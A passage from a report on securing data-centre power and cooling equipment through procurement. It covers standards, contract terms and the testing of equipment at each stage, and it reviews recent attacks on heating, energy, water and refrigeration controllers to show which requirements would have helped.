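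PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, planned to start a registry of large electricity users on 12 October. FERC rejected PJM's plan to have some of them cut off first in an emergency because it considered such cutoffs a matter for the states, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

Grid reliability is the main reason for treating data centres as a separate group. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 MW in total to switch to backup power almost at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus. Howland (2026) reports in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* that MISO, another regional operator, has proposed reliability requirements for users above 50 MW, with a separate category, "computational loads", for those with at least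 25 MW of IT equipment. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

These were still proposals, and they mainly concern how data centres behave electrically, but they could matter for security later. If NERC began to register large data centres for reliability, it could also apply cyber standards to them. It would have good reason to, because an attacker who controlled the power equipment at several sites could deliberately cause a sudden drop like the one in Virginia.

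### Filling the gaps with voluntary standards

For power and cooling, the most useful standard is IEC 62443, a family of documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission on securing industrial control systems. Its parts assign duties to different companies, which makes it easy to use in contracts:

| Part | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2-4 | Installers and maintenance companies | Accounts, remote access and updates during their work |
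| 3-2 | The owner or its designer | Dividing the plant into zones and setting a security level for each |
| 3-3 | The company that assembles the whole system | What the system must be able to do at each level |
| 4-1 | The equipment maker | Secure development, including outside components and the handling of flaws |
| 4-2 | The equipment maker | What each device must be able to do at each level |

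IEC 62443 has four security levels, based on the attacker that the system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, level 3 covers skilled attackers with moderate resources, and level 4 covers equally skilled attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation. A contract that asks only for "IEC 62443 compliance" could get a device at level 1, but the requirements to identify connecting devices and check who sent a message begin at level 2. A buyer should state the part of the standard and the level, and ask for certification of the exact product and version.

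IEC 62443 does not require makers to give customers an SBOM, so the contract should cite CISA's minimum elements separately. European standards bodies are drawing on IEC 62443 for standards that will support the Cyber Resilience Act, so a maker that follows IEC 62443 now may have less to do in 2027.

Data-centre standards such as the Uptime Institute's tiers and TIA-942 concentrate on keeping the building running. Their requirements include spare power and cooling, cabling and physical protection. A building can earn a high rating even if its chillers accept commands from anyone on their network.

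The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examined widely used general security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Its *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concluded that they were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply.

Several of the gaps it found affect equipment requirements. They include how an attack can spread through the management zone, how much firmware the owner has to trust, and buyers' weak bargaining position. The standards also don't define attacks such as stealing model weights or corrupting a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

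The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI equipment needs something different. That is stricter than NIST's plan for supercomputers, which starts from the moderate set. The foundation would also treat the management network as the most privileged in the building and vet firmware suppliers. Its analysis covers only data centres that one company owns and uses for training, so a provider that rents servers to many customers would have to add protections between customers. The analysis mentions operational technology only briefly, so a sensible combination is the high-impact controls for the servers and IEC 62443 for the plant.

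### Uniform or risk-based rules

Vought justifies M-26-05 by arguing that no single method suits every agency. A weather office and a weapons laboratory face different attackers, and a form that every supplier signs can become routine paperwork for lawyers. The SolarWinds attack shows the weakness of self-attestation, since a company can follow good practices and sign in good faith while an intruder is inside its build system. Vought's complaint that M-22-18 neglected hardware is only partly fair, because that memo covered firmware, including the firmware in a BMC, though not the chips themselves.

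However, the memorandum offers no evidence that separate agency policies will work better, and they may cost suppliers more. The law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) points out that contractors can no longer rely on a single federal framework and must follow each agency's requirements. The EU made a similar argument for the Cyber Resilience Act, saying that differing national rules burden companies and leave them unsure of the law.

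Risk-based rules also depend on each agency knowing what it owns, because it can't tailor protection to a chiller or other device it has not recorded. A recent study by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, found that only 7 of the 22 civilian agencies it reviewed had fully met the requirement to inventory their networked OT and similar devices, which was due in September 2024.

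The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited this finding in October 2026 when it called on CISA to issue a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that the coalition wants the directive to cover inventories, network segmentation, remote access, configuration and tested backups. Each agency would also name a senior official or office responsible for OT. The coalition says a common baseline would let CISA measure progress across the government. The coalition's members include companies that sell OT security products and would gain from such a rule. CISA declined to comment.

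The watchdog's figures support the coalition less than it suggests, because the White House already required the inventory from all those agencies and most did not meet the requirement. The coalition's answer, enforcement and a named official, is plausible. In many buildings the facilities team runs the chillers and the IT department runs the network, so each can assume the other is responsible. A directive would not bind private data centres, but the coalition expects them to treat it as a sign of good practice. They can appoint an official without waiting for a directive.

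The dispute is easier to resolve if the rules for evidence are separate from the rules for protection. Uniform rules suit SBOMs, proof of device identity, disclosure of flaws and end-of-support dates, because suppliers can prepare one answer for all customers and buyers can compare products. Uniform rules also help customers with little bargaining power.

Protective measures need more room for judgement. Requiring encryption for every OT message would slow protective relays for almost no benefit, while a rule loose enough for every relay would be too weak for a supplier's remote connection. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same requirements for everyone but lets a maker justify an exception in writing. Private contracts can use the same method, but the buyer should see the justification and be able to reject it.

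## Write the requirements into each stage from design to retirement

A buyer can refuse a cooling controller most easily before ordering it. Refusing is harder once the controller has arrived, and much harder once servers depend on it. Each requirement therefore needs a stage at which somebody checks it, and a consequence that the buyer can still realistically apply if it isn't met.

| Stage | Evidence to demand | Who checks it | If it is missing |
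|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A list of connected equipment, with each item's network zone, security level and outside connections | The owner's security lead and plant engineer | The owner does not issue the tender |
| Tender | A sample SBOM and HBOM, the date support ends, and answers on remote access | The owner's security and purchasing staff | The bid fails, or the owner records a temporary waiver |
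| Factory test | Results for the exact model and firmware version | An engineer or laboratory that the owner chooses | The maker does not ship |
| Delivery | A custody record, serial numbers and signed firmware values | Receiving staff | The equipment stays in locked storage |
| Commissioning | Test results from the site and a list of every account and connection | A commissioning agent who does not work for the builder | The owner withholds the last payment |
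| Operation | An SBOM for each release, notices of flaws, and a quarterly list of people with access | The operator | The operator restricts the supplier's access and claims the agreed penalty |
| Change of supplier or firmware | A new SBOM, new known-good values and test results from one device | The staff who judged the tender | The operator keeps the old version, or isolates the device if that version is unsafe |
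| Retirement | Records of revoked certificates, erased memory and destroyed parts | The operator and somebody from outside the plant team | The equipment does not leave the site |

### Two products tested at every stage

The next table applies these stages to Halden Cooling's CC-40, the fictional chiller controller, and to a rack of eight accelerator servers. Each server has the 20 sets of firmware in the earlier example, so the rack has 160. A product passes a stage only if every statement in its cell is true.

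| Stage | The cooling controller passes if | The accelerator rack passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The plant can run without Halden's remote service | Neither the plant network nor customers can reach the BMCs |
| Tender | The sample SBOM lists LongSum, even if its details are unknown, and free updates last for the planned 15 years of use | A sample attestation report from the same configuration passes on the owner's own verifier |
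| Factory test | It refuses an unsigned update, an unknown certificate and a request for 33 °C water | A sample server refuses unsigned firmware and an older release with a known flaw |
| Delivery | The seals are intact, and the serial number and firmware hash match Halden's signed record | The parts in all eight servers match the factory's signed list |
| Commissioning | It holds a safe setting while the network restarts, ignores plain Modbus and rejects the installer's password | All 160 firmware reports have valid signatures, the right serial numbers and known-good values |
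| Operation | A Halden technician cannot connect without the operator's approval | After a restart, a server with unapproved firmware stays off the network |
| Change | The update runs on a standby chiller for two weeks and leaves the settings as they were | One updated server matches the new known-good values, and its SBOM lists the corrected component |
| Retirement | The plant refuses its certificate, and a reset has removed its settings and passwords | The verifier rejects all eight servers, and staff have erased or destroyed their drives and BMC memory |

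Most of the factory tests check the design, so testing one unit of each model and firmware version is enough. The delivery and commissioning tests have to cover every unit, because any one server may contain a swapped part. Several of the tests also require the equipment to refuse something, such as an unauthorised command, because a chiller can cool water correctly and still accept commands from anyone.

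For the tender, CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) lists twelve criteria, with questions to put to makers of OT, and CISA says the criteria match level 3 of IEC 62443. CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025), a short fact sheet on the same criteria for buyers of controllers and operator displays, is easier to attach to a tender. One of the longer guide's more revealing questions is which protections the maker assumes the customer already has. CISA advises against products that rely entirely on attackers never reaching the OT network. It also wants controllers that stay up during a security scan, which is simpler and safer to test at the factory than later.

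### Terms to put in the contract

Energy companies have shared model wording for these contracts for more than a decade. The Energy Sector Control Systems Working Group (2014) produced an early version with US government funding. The most recent is *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), an association of US electric companies, updated in June. *Battery Supply Chain Security* (Stewart, Culler and colleagues, 2024) offers sample terms from Idaho National Laboratory for battery systems, which data centres also buy.

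The deadlines in the example terms below are starting points for negotiation.

| Subject | Example term in plain words | Closest published wording |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | The supplier provides a full SBOM that meets CISA's 2026 minimum with every firmware release, and corrects errors within ten working days | EEI asks for an SBOM, but not with each release. Stewart and colleagues add an HBOM |
| Reporting attacks | The supplier tells the owner within 24 hours of learning of an attack that could affect the product or the site | EEI says "immediately" |
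| Reporting flaws | The supplier reports a flaw within 30 days, or within 24 hours if attackers are using it | EEI and Stewart and colleagues both allow 30 days |
| Fixing flaws | The supplier offers a workaround within three days and fixes critical flaws within 14 days and others within 90 | EEI suggests 7, 14 or 21 days |
| Support period | Security updates are free until a stated date | CISA wants a period that reflects the product's intended life |
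| Unique credentials | No two devices leave the factory with the same password or private key | CISA asks makers to eliminate default passwords |
| Signed updates | The device refuses firmware without the supplier's valid signature | EEI asks for a published hash |
| Remote access | The supplier connects only through the owner's gateway, in sessions that the owner approves, records and can end | EEI lets the owner withdraw permission at any time |
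| Right to test | The owner or its laboratory may scan, open and analyse the product without losing the warranty | Stewart and colleagues allow inspection to check an SBOM or HBOM |
| Sub-suppliers | The supplier puts these duties in its own contracts and answers to the owner if a sub-supplier fails | EEI gives suppliers 30 days to pass on another company's update |

Buyers who copy published clauses should check the numbers. EEI says that suppliers must deliver critical updates from other companies sooner than ordinary ones, but it suggests limits of 30, 60 or 90 days for critical updates and 30 days for ordinary ones. The 30-day limit is also hard to meet. Gigabyte published its advisory on the MegaRAC flaw 45 days after AMI disclosed it in March 2025. A workaround within a few days is more realistic and protects the owner while the brands build and test their own versions of the fix.

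EEI requests a hash, which gives weaker protection than a signature. An attacker who can replace the firmware on a supplier's website may also be able to replace the hash beside it, but cannot produce the supplier's signature without the supplier's private key. EEI also has no clause on attestation, so buyers of servers have to write their own.

Adding every available clause has drawbacks. The consultant Tom Alrich (2020) criticised an earlier version of EEI's wording for going beyond the risks in NERC's supply-chain standard, arguing that buyers could end up paying to reduce risks they had never identified. NERC's *Supply Chain Procurement Language* (2025), a voluntary guideline, also warns that template terms can create new risks if nobody vets them. Buyers can guard against this by deleting any clause that has no matching test and no person to check it.

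Contracts should also set a consequence for missing a deadline. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) advises water utilities to include both notification deadlines and penalties for missing them in supplier contracts. If an SBOM proves materially wrong, the sample terms from Stewart and colleagues let the buyer take any remedy, including removing the equipment. The terms do not specify who pays for the removal, so the contract should.

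Even a well-written penalty may cover only a small part of the damage. Suppliers often cap their liability at the price of the goods, and a $2,000 controller can interrupt a training run worth millions. Withholding payment until the equipment passes therefore gives the buyer more leverage than suing afterwards. Stewart and colleagues similarly argue that contract terms mainly shift liability and will not by themselves prevent a major security event.

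The contract should also prevent the supplier from changing the terms without the buyer's agreement. *Procurement & Vendor Risk* (2026), a data-centre checklist from the law firm Perkins Coie, warns against incorporating a licence agreement hosted online into a contract, because the supplier could alter the buyer's rights by editing it. The same risk applies to support periods and access rules.

### When a supplier refuses

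Accelerator makers with long waiting lists can refuse almost any contract term. NERC says that most vendors still struggle to produce credible SBOMs and HBOMs, and that overly rigid terms can delay purchases. SBOM clauses were still uncommon in US government tenders in late 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors*. A large buyer can still insist on detailed disclosure, as the Pentagon did when it told suppliers to Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system, to list all hardware, software, firmware, microelectronics and raw materials.

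Buyers without that power should decide in advance which terms they can give up, based on whether they can make up for a missing feature later. If an accelerator maker won't let the buyer's laboratory examine its firmware, an independent S.A.F.E. review may be an acceptable substitute. If a chiller maker can't finish its SBOM, Stewart and colleagues would accept an incomplete one with a summary of the gaps and a commitment to fill them. But a buyer can't add a root of trust to a finished chip, so signed measurements should be a condition of the order.

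If a refusal leaves a serious risk, Stewart and colleagues advise buyers to confirm that they can reduce the risk another way before they proceed, and otherwise to change the design. For example, an owner could buy a chiller whose maker insists on remote control, but only if the chiller works with the remote connection unplugged.

Small suppliers may refuse terms that do not fit them. A contractor who works alone from one laptop, for example, has no use for a clause about managing staff accounts. The site can instead lend the contractor a computer and escort them, which Stewart and colleagues treat as one of the lower-risk arrangements.

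Each accepted gap becomes a waiver, and waivers tend to outlast the reasons for them. A waiver should list the missing requirement, the temporary protection, the person responsible, the end date and what happens on that date. Suppose Halden cannot turn on protected Modbus until its next release. The owner might accept the CC-40 for six months behind a firewall that lets only the plant controller write to it. If the release doesn't arrive by then, Halden pays for another maker's controller. Without that last term, extending the waiver would be the easiest choice in month six.

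Stewart and colleagues suggest counting exceptions and periodically checking whether the reasons for them still hold. The count should include emergency purchases, because a technician who buys a replacement switch on a payment card bypasses every test in the tables. NERC recommends completing the contract and risk assessment after an emergency purchase. The replacement still needs the delivery and commissioning tests before it joins the network.

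### Handover from the builder

Construction delays can leave less time for security tests because commissioning comes last. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, developers' demand for fast construction often leaves schedules with little or no spare time. Owners can protect the tests by making them a condition of completion in the construction schedule, alongside the generator load tests.

Construction contracts already have a suitable mechanism in performance guarantees. JD Supra's *Critical Performance Guarantees in Data Center Construction Contracts* describes guarantees that a building will meet its reliability tier, which typically require the contractor to keep correcting any shortfall until the building complies. The article also advises developers to hire an independent commissioning agent early and to start contractors' warranties no sooner than tier certification. Owners can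 apply the same timing rule to security support. Otherwise, a year of a controller's five-year support could pass while it sits in a warehouse.

Contractors need wide access during construction. They create shared accounts, connect laptops to controllers and sometimes install a modem because the site has no network yet. This access is easy to forget once the site opens. At handover, the builder should list every account, key, modem and remote connection. The operator then changes the passwords, replaces the temporary certificates and tries to log in with the builder's old details, which should fail every time. Repeating the test a month later is useful because technicians often return to fix defects.

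For suppliers that keep some access, EEI requires a quarterly review of who still needs it and prompt notice when a technician leaves or no longer needs access. The operator should disable the technician's account without waiting for the supplier, and set accounts to expire unless somebody renews them.

Handover is also the time to prove that the operator can manage without the vendor. CISA asks whether a product lets staff do what they need on their own. Staff can test this by wiping a spare CC-40 and restoring it from backup without calling Halden.

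### Who is responsible, including in a rented building

In many projects the builder buys the chillers, so the owner has no contract with their manufacturer. The manufacturer's promises about flaws and updates are therefore made to the builder, which may have moved on to another site when the first flaw appears. The construction contract should transfer the rights under those promises to the owner at handover and require that each manufacturer receive the operator's address for security notices.

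A rented building adds a tenant that depends on equipment it does not control:

| Party | In a building that the owner uses itself | In a rented building |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Sets the requirements, pays for the tests and approves waivers | Does this for power, cooling and doors, and reports the results to tenants |
| Operator | Maintains the inventory, certificates, updates and access list | Does this for the plant, and for tenants' servers only if they pay for it |
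| Tenant | None | Sets requirements for its own servers and network, and runs its own verifier |
| Builder | Buys to the specification, passes the terms to subcontractors and closes its access | Does the same for the landlord, and for any tenant that hires it |
| Equipment maker | Supplies evidence, updates and notices to the owner | Supplies them to whichever party owns the product |

Some equipment, such as the coolant distribution unit that pumps liquid between the building's cooling system and the racks, may belong to either the landlord or the tenant. The unit's controller can overheat the tenant's servers and may also connect to the landlord's plant network. The lease should name one party to patch it and specify which network it joins. NERC recommends written responsibility matrices for shared cloud services, and the same kind of document would help here.

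A tenant rarely gets to inspect the landlord's chillers. The landlord has a fair reason to refuse, because a list of weaknesses in shared cooling could endanger the other tenants. An independent assessor's report can settle most of this. The lease should also require:

- notice within 24 hours of an attack on the plant or on a supplier that can reach it
- an answer within one working day when the tenant asks whether a named component is in the plant
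- notice of any waiver that affects the tenant's cooling, power or doors.

The landlord can give those answers only if its own contracts allow it to share what it learns from the SBOMs. It should therefore name tenants as permitted recipients when it negotiates the confidentiality terms.

A company that leases an entire building before construction can write its requirements into the design, while one that rents a few racks mostly has to choose among existing landlords. In CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, Jeffrey Knight of InfraShield expects contracts with large tenants to cover the origin of hardware, firmware updates and disclosure of flaws. His company works on infrastructure security, so he stands to gain from such terms, but large tenants have the bargaining power to get them.

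### Using the evidence after opening

A site can collect thousands of SBOMs, certificates and test reports that nobody opens. For each document, the owner should name a person who reads it and a decision that depends on it. Software can reject an SBOM with blank fields, but an engineer still has to read the part of a firmware review that lists unfixed flaws. Twice a year, the security lead can pick a component at random and give staff an hour to name every device that contains it. If they can't, the problem may be the inventory, the SBOMs or the staff's access to them, and it is better to find out which before another widely used component turns out to have a serious flaw, as Log4j did.

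Buyers should ask the tender questions again when something changes at the supplier. NERC's triggers for reviewing a contract include mergers, new products and renewal dates, and it lists automatic renewals separately because they can pass unnoticed. EEI requires 180 days' notice before a supplier changes the countries that maintain its product, but it requires notice of a new owner only in its clauses on cloud services. Buyers should require that notice for equipment too, because a company that buys Halden also gains the ability to sign the CC-40's firmware.

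Replacing a supplier in a hurry is risky too. Knight recommends preparing for quick substitutions in case sanctions rule out a product line, and having staff escalate unexplained price changes and offers from unofficial resellers. A second approved controller, already tested on site, would make those offers less tempting.

Neither EEI nor CISA says how many people this work takes or what it costs. As a rough estimate, if a site buys 150 models of connected equipment and each takes two days of reading and three of testing, the work comes to 750 working days, or between three and four people for a year. At $1,000 a day, that would cost $750,000, plus the cost of testing individual units, though software can run many of those tests. Several sites with the same designs could share most of that cost.

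### Retiring equipment without leaving keys behind

Equipment often stays in use after its support ends. The inventory should show the date support ends for each product, and the budget should include a replacement at least two years before then, because switchgear and chillers can have long delivery times. CISA warns that warranties and support agreements often tie software to an operating system that is no longer supported. Buyers should require the supplier to move the software to a supported system at no extra charge. A contract that lets a local engineering firm service the product helps if the maker goes out of business.

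When equipment does leave, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for secure storage, a record of everyone who has held it, and destruction, so that nobody can recover sensitive data or model weights. Drives are the obvious concern, but BMCs and controllers may also hold administrator passwords, network keys and certificates, and a factory reset does not always erase them. Owners should ask for the erasure procedure in the tender, then test it by resetting a device and searching its memory.

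When retiring a device, the operator should first revoke its site certificates, in case it disappears on its way to the recycler. The private key that the maker put in each accelerator usually cannot be erased, so the verifier must also stop accepting the accelerator's serial number. The owner can then resell the accelerators without letting them back into the network. Warranty terms often require the customer to return a failed drive or circuit board, so the contract should let the owner keep and destroy any part that stores data.

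Shared keys are harder to retire. If a protective relay shares a key with its whole group, the operator has to change the key in every other relay before the retired relay leaves. EEI allows 30 days for an emergency change of keys, which is reasonable for a planned retirement but too long after a theft. A buyer could ask for a 24-hour limit and have the maker demonstrate during commissioning that it can be met.

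## Compare the requirements with how energy and industrial systems were attacked

A buyer who cannot get every contract term needs to know which ones would have stopped real attacks. Detailed accounts of attacks on data-centre power and cooling are scarce, so most of the evidence must come from other sites with similar controllers. Since 2024 attackers have disrupted heating, wind and solar farms, water systems and refrigeration, and in several cases investigators have published enough detail to trace the attackers' route.

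### Heating in Lviv, January 2024

In January 2024, attackers cut off the heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, the industrial-security company that published the main technical account, linked the attack to FrostyGoop, malware that sends Modbus commands. Dragos thinks the attackers may have got in nine months earlier through an unidentified flaw in an internet-facing router.

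That router was barely separated from the heating controllers, so the attackers could send Modbus commands from their own computers. The controllers could not check who sent the commands. The controllers began to report wrong measurements, which the heating system acted on. The attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked monitoring, so the operators could not see what was happening.

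### Wind, solar and heat plants in Poland, December 2025

The best-documented case is a set of attacks on 29 December 2025 that hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, covers all of these attacks except the one on the smaller combined heat and power plant.

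Each farm used a FortiGate device as both its firewall and its remote-access gateway. The gateway was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Some of the devices had gone for long periods with known flaws that let outsiders run code on them. The attackers reset every FortiGate, which destroyed most of the logs, so CERT Polska could not establish whether they had used a flaw or a stolen password. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many farms.

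Inside the farms, the attackers relied on default passwords. They logged in to the Hitachi controllers that link a farm to its grid operator and loaded corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. They deleted all the files on another make of controller. They also reset the converters that connect serial equipment to the network, changed the passwords and assigned unreachable addresses to slow down repairs. At two farms they disabled protective relays through a default account that would have been off if the installers had followed Hitachi's instructions.

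The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, although the national grid would have remained stable even without all 30 farms.

Hitachi had already added a signature check in version 13.2.1 that could have rejected the corrupted firmware, but owners had to turn it on, and none had. Three of the four firmware versions in use were too old to include it. A flaw in the check, CVE-2024-2617, also let an attacker bypass it in versions before 13.7.7.

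The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Attackers had been stealing its passwords since the spring, and got in through remote-access accounts without multi-factor authentication. On 29 December they tried to wipe its computers, but security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the wiping on more than 100 machines. The attackers also used a remote console, the kind of access a BMC provides, to start a server from their own disk image and overwrite parts of its disks.

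The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), released in August, the attackers reached it from a wind farm. They got through the farm's firewall and logged in to a mobile router whose SIM card connected it to the grid operator's private mobile network, where any device could connect to any other. The attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default administrator password and was also connected to the plant's control network.

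The attackers explored the plant for a week, then sent stop commands to the Siemens controllers that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment, and locked them with a new password. Staff restored the factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The grid operator required its control traffic to reach the farm's equipment over a serial line, which makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to get into the operator's own systems, and the farm complied. But nobody had set requirements for the mobile router's administration page, and the installer connected it to a network that the compromised firewall managed. A buyer who specifies protected commands should therefore also specify how technicians log in to each device, including devices that only relay messages.

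### Water systems in the United States, 2026

Far less is publicly known about the attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. TechCentral.ie's *Fridge hacking investigation switches focus to Iran* dates attacks on US water supplies to July 2026. Greig reports that much of the equipment should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or no passwords, and was not separated from other networks. Neither account describes any physical damage.

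The same weakness had appeared in 2023, when attackers compromised controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics at several US water facilities. Those devices were also on the internet with default passwords, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques*.

### Refrigeration in Europe, October and November 2026

On the night of 11–12 October, attackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and other food businesses. Freezers normally run a heater briefly to melt ice, and the attackers set it to high temperatures. CERT-FR, the French government's incident-response team, describes heavy stock losses and at least 15 fires in *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). It also links the campaign to attacks on Schneider Electric equipment at small hydroelectric sites,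 where the effects were moderate. Techniques de l'Ingénieur puts the food losses at tens of millions of euros.

The first official alert, CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), warned owners not to expose the controllers' management pages to the internet. Later versions added Copeland and Dixell-branded controllers. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, ruled out a sophisticated attack and blamed basic security failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*.

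Outdated software may also have helped the attackers. Danfoss told Tom's Guide (*Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*) that some of the compromised models no longer received security updates, and that owners of a newer model had not installed available updates. In August the security company Claroty had disclosed a way to bypass that newer model's login. *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs*, an article on a French developers' site, describes it as a hidden login that accepted a code worked out from the date. Claroty declined to link its findings to the attack. If the attackers used the hidden login, changing the default password would not have kept them out.

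A second wave began on 1–2 November and reached at least ten countries. Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks on European refrigeration systems threaten food security* reports that at least 17 Dutch businesses had default passwords on unsecured networks, and that in Germany the attackers targeted a company that maintained shops' refrigeration remotely. The Swedish chain ICA said that all 23 of its affected stores had connected their equipment outside its managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

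Attackers also reached cold stores at three sites of France's national blood service through an equipment supplier. The Indian Express' *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe* reports that alarms alerted staff, who moved the blood before any of it spoiled.

France blames the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran denies the accusation. American intelligence agencies reportedly have low confidence that Iran was responsible, and no government has formally attributed the second wave, according to Cybernews' *Iran or Russia?*.

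The European Commission and ENISA issued a joint statement on 4 November, and CISA and four other US agencies issued a warning the next day. *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CISA named login bypasses, injected code and weak configurations as possible ways in. The agencies advised owners to take controllers off the internet, change default passwords, replace unsupported devices and keep tested backups offline. MeriTalk adds that they recommended safe operating limits and alarms for deviations. Neither account lists SBOMs among the measures.

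On 10 November, ENISA said the attacks showed "gaps" in security and rated the cyber threat to the EU as "substantial" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Cyber attacks on supermarket fridges across Europe show 'gaps' in security*).

### Which requirements would have helped

The table assumes that the owner had fully applied each requirement before the attack, and that signed firmware includes a check against older versions. A question mark means the judgement depends on facts that nobody has established publicly. The larger Polish heat plant is not in the table because the attack there mainly hit office-type computers rather than plant equipment.

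| Attack | SBOM | Device authentication | Signed firmware | Inventory | No internet exposure or default passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lviv heating | No difference (?): the Modbus commands needed no software flaw, and the router's flaw is unidentified | Prevented (?): the controllers would have refused the attackers' computers | Limited: the controllers would have refused the older firmware | Faster response (?): staff could have spotted the wrong firmware version | Limited (?): a router has to be online, but its management page does not |
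| Polish wind and solar farms | No difference (?): owners could find the FortiGate flaws by product name | No difference (?): the attackers logged in as users | Limited (?): it would have blocked the corrupted firmware, but not the deletions and resets | Faster response: staff would have known what to replace and which firmware to load | Limited: operators' computers with changed passwords survived |
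| Smaller Polish heat plant | No difference (?): nobody knows how the attackers logged in to the router | Limited (?): the Siemens controllers could have refused the stop command, unless the hijacked controller had permission to send it | No difference: the attackers used ordinary commands | Faster response: investigators first looked for an internet connection and only later learned of the mobile one | Prevented (?): the way in was a default password, but the attackers might have found another |
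| US water systems | No difference (?): the reported weaknesses were in the set-up | Limited (?): devices could have refused outsiders, but the attackers' exact method is not public | No difference (?): neither account mentions altered firmware | Limited (?): owners could have found devices that should not have been online | Prevented (?): much of the equipment had these weaknesses |
| Refrigeration controllers | No difference (?): the known flaws were already public under the products' names | Limited (?): it would have stopped strangers, but not someone using a maintenance company's access | Faster response (?): owners could have checked whether a reset controller was clean | Limited (?): it would have revealed unsupported models and unmanaged connections | Prevented at many sites (?), but not at those reached through a supplier |

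The SBOM column is the weakest because these owners did not need to find a hidden component. CISA had published *Copeland XWEB and XWEB Pro* on 26 February, more than seven months before the first refrigeration attack, so an owner needed only a list of controllers and the willingness to update them.

The flaws in that CISA advisory could let an attacker bypass the login and run code on the controller. An SBOM would have been more useful if the flaws had been in code that several brands shared without disclosing it, as with MegaRAC. It would not have revealed a login that the maker had hidden in its own code, although an independent source-code review might have.

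Owners need an inventory because they cannot change the password on a device that nobody has recorded, although an inventory does not block attacks by itself. It also has to list every name used for a product. The XWEB controllers carry both the Copeland and Dixell names, so an owner who searched for only one could have missed some of them.

Signed firmware might have helped most after the refrigeration attacks. In its first alert, CERT-FR told owners to reset suspect controllers to factory settings, but according to Tom's Guide it later warned that a reset alone would not make a controller safe. Owners with attestation could have checked each controller's firmware before reconnecting it, while those without it had to trust the reset or replace the device.

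Several things that limited the damage are not in the table. Detection software stopped the erasure at the larger Polish plant, backups of the control programs shortened the outage at the smaller one, and working alarms saved the French blood. Manual control matters too. A butcher in Athens told reporters that he could not override refrigerators that attackers had set to 150 °C, and Yeni Şafak reports that a technician needed two hours to regain control.

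### How often suppliers are the way in

Some suppliers contributed to these attacks by shipping default passwords or flawed software. In Germany and at the French blood service, the attackers went through a supplier's business. Investigators have not reported that an attacker tampered with a product before delivery in any of these cases, which is the danger that signed updates and checks on a component's origin mainly address.

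Five cases are too few to show how common each route is, and the larger datasets do not settle it either. ENISA analysed nearly 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and classed about 18% of the threats as aimed at OT, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*, but that figure does not cover how attackers got in. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found in its 2025 survey of industrial operators that about half of the incidents they reported began with unauthorised external access, a category that could include a contractor's stolen password, a flaw in a remote-access product or a controller left open to the internet.

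These causes are hard to separate, even in a careful count. The Polish manufacturer attacked on 29 December had a Fortinet device that was once vulnerable, and criminals had published its stolen configuration on a forum. The attackers later logged in with credentials they already held. Analysts could attribute the attack to either a supplier's flaw or a stolen password.

Counts of exposed devices are more reliable, but they measure only the opportunity for attack. VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* reports a count of one American maker's controllers by Censys, a company that scans the internet. According to Coker, Censys also found that the number of exposed refrigeration controllers of the types attacked had fallen by 53% by 5 November. Owners or their suppliers could evidently disconnect many of them within weeks once they had a reason to.

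### Intrusions that nobody reports

Attacks with visible results are overrepresented in public cases, because a company may never notice an intruder who copies files through a supplier's connection. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for months.

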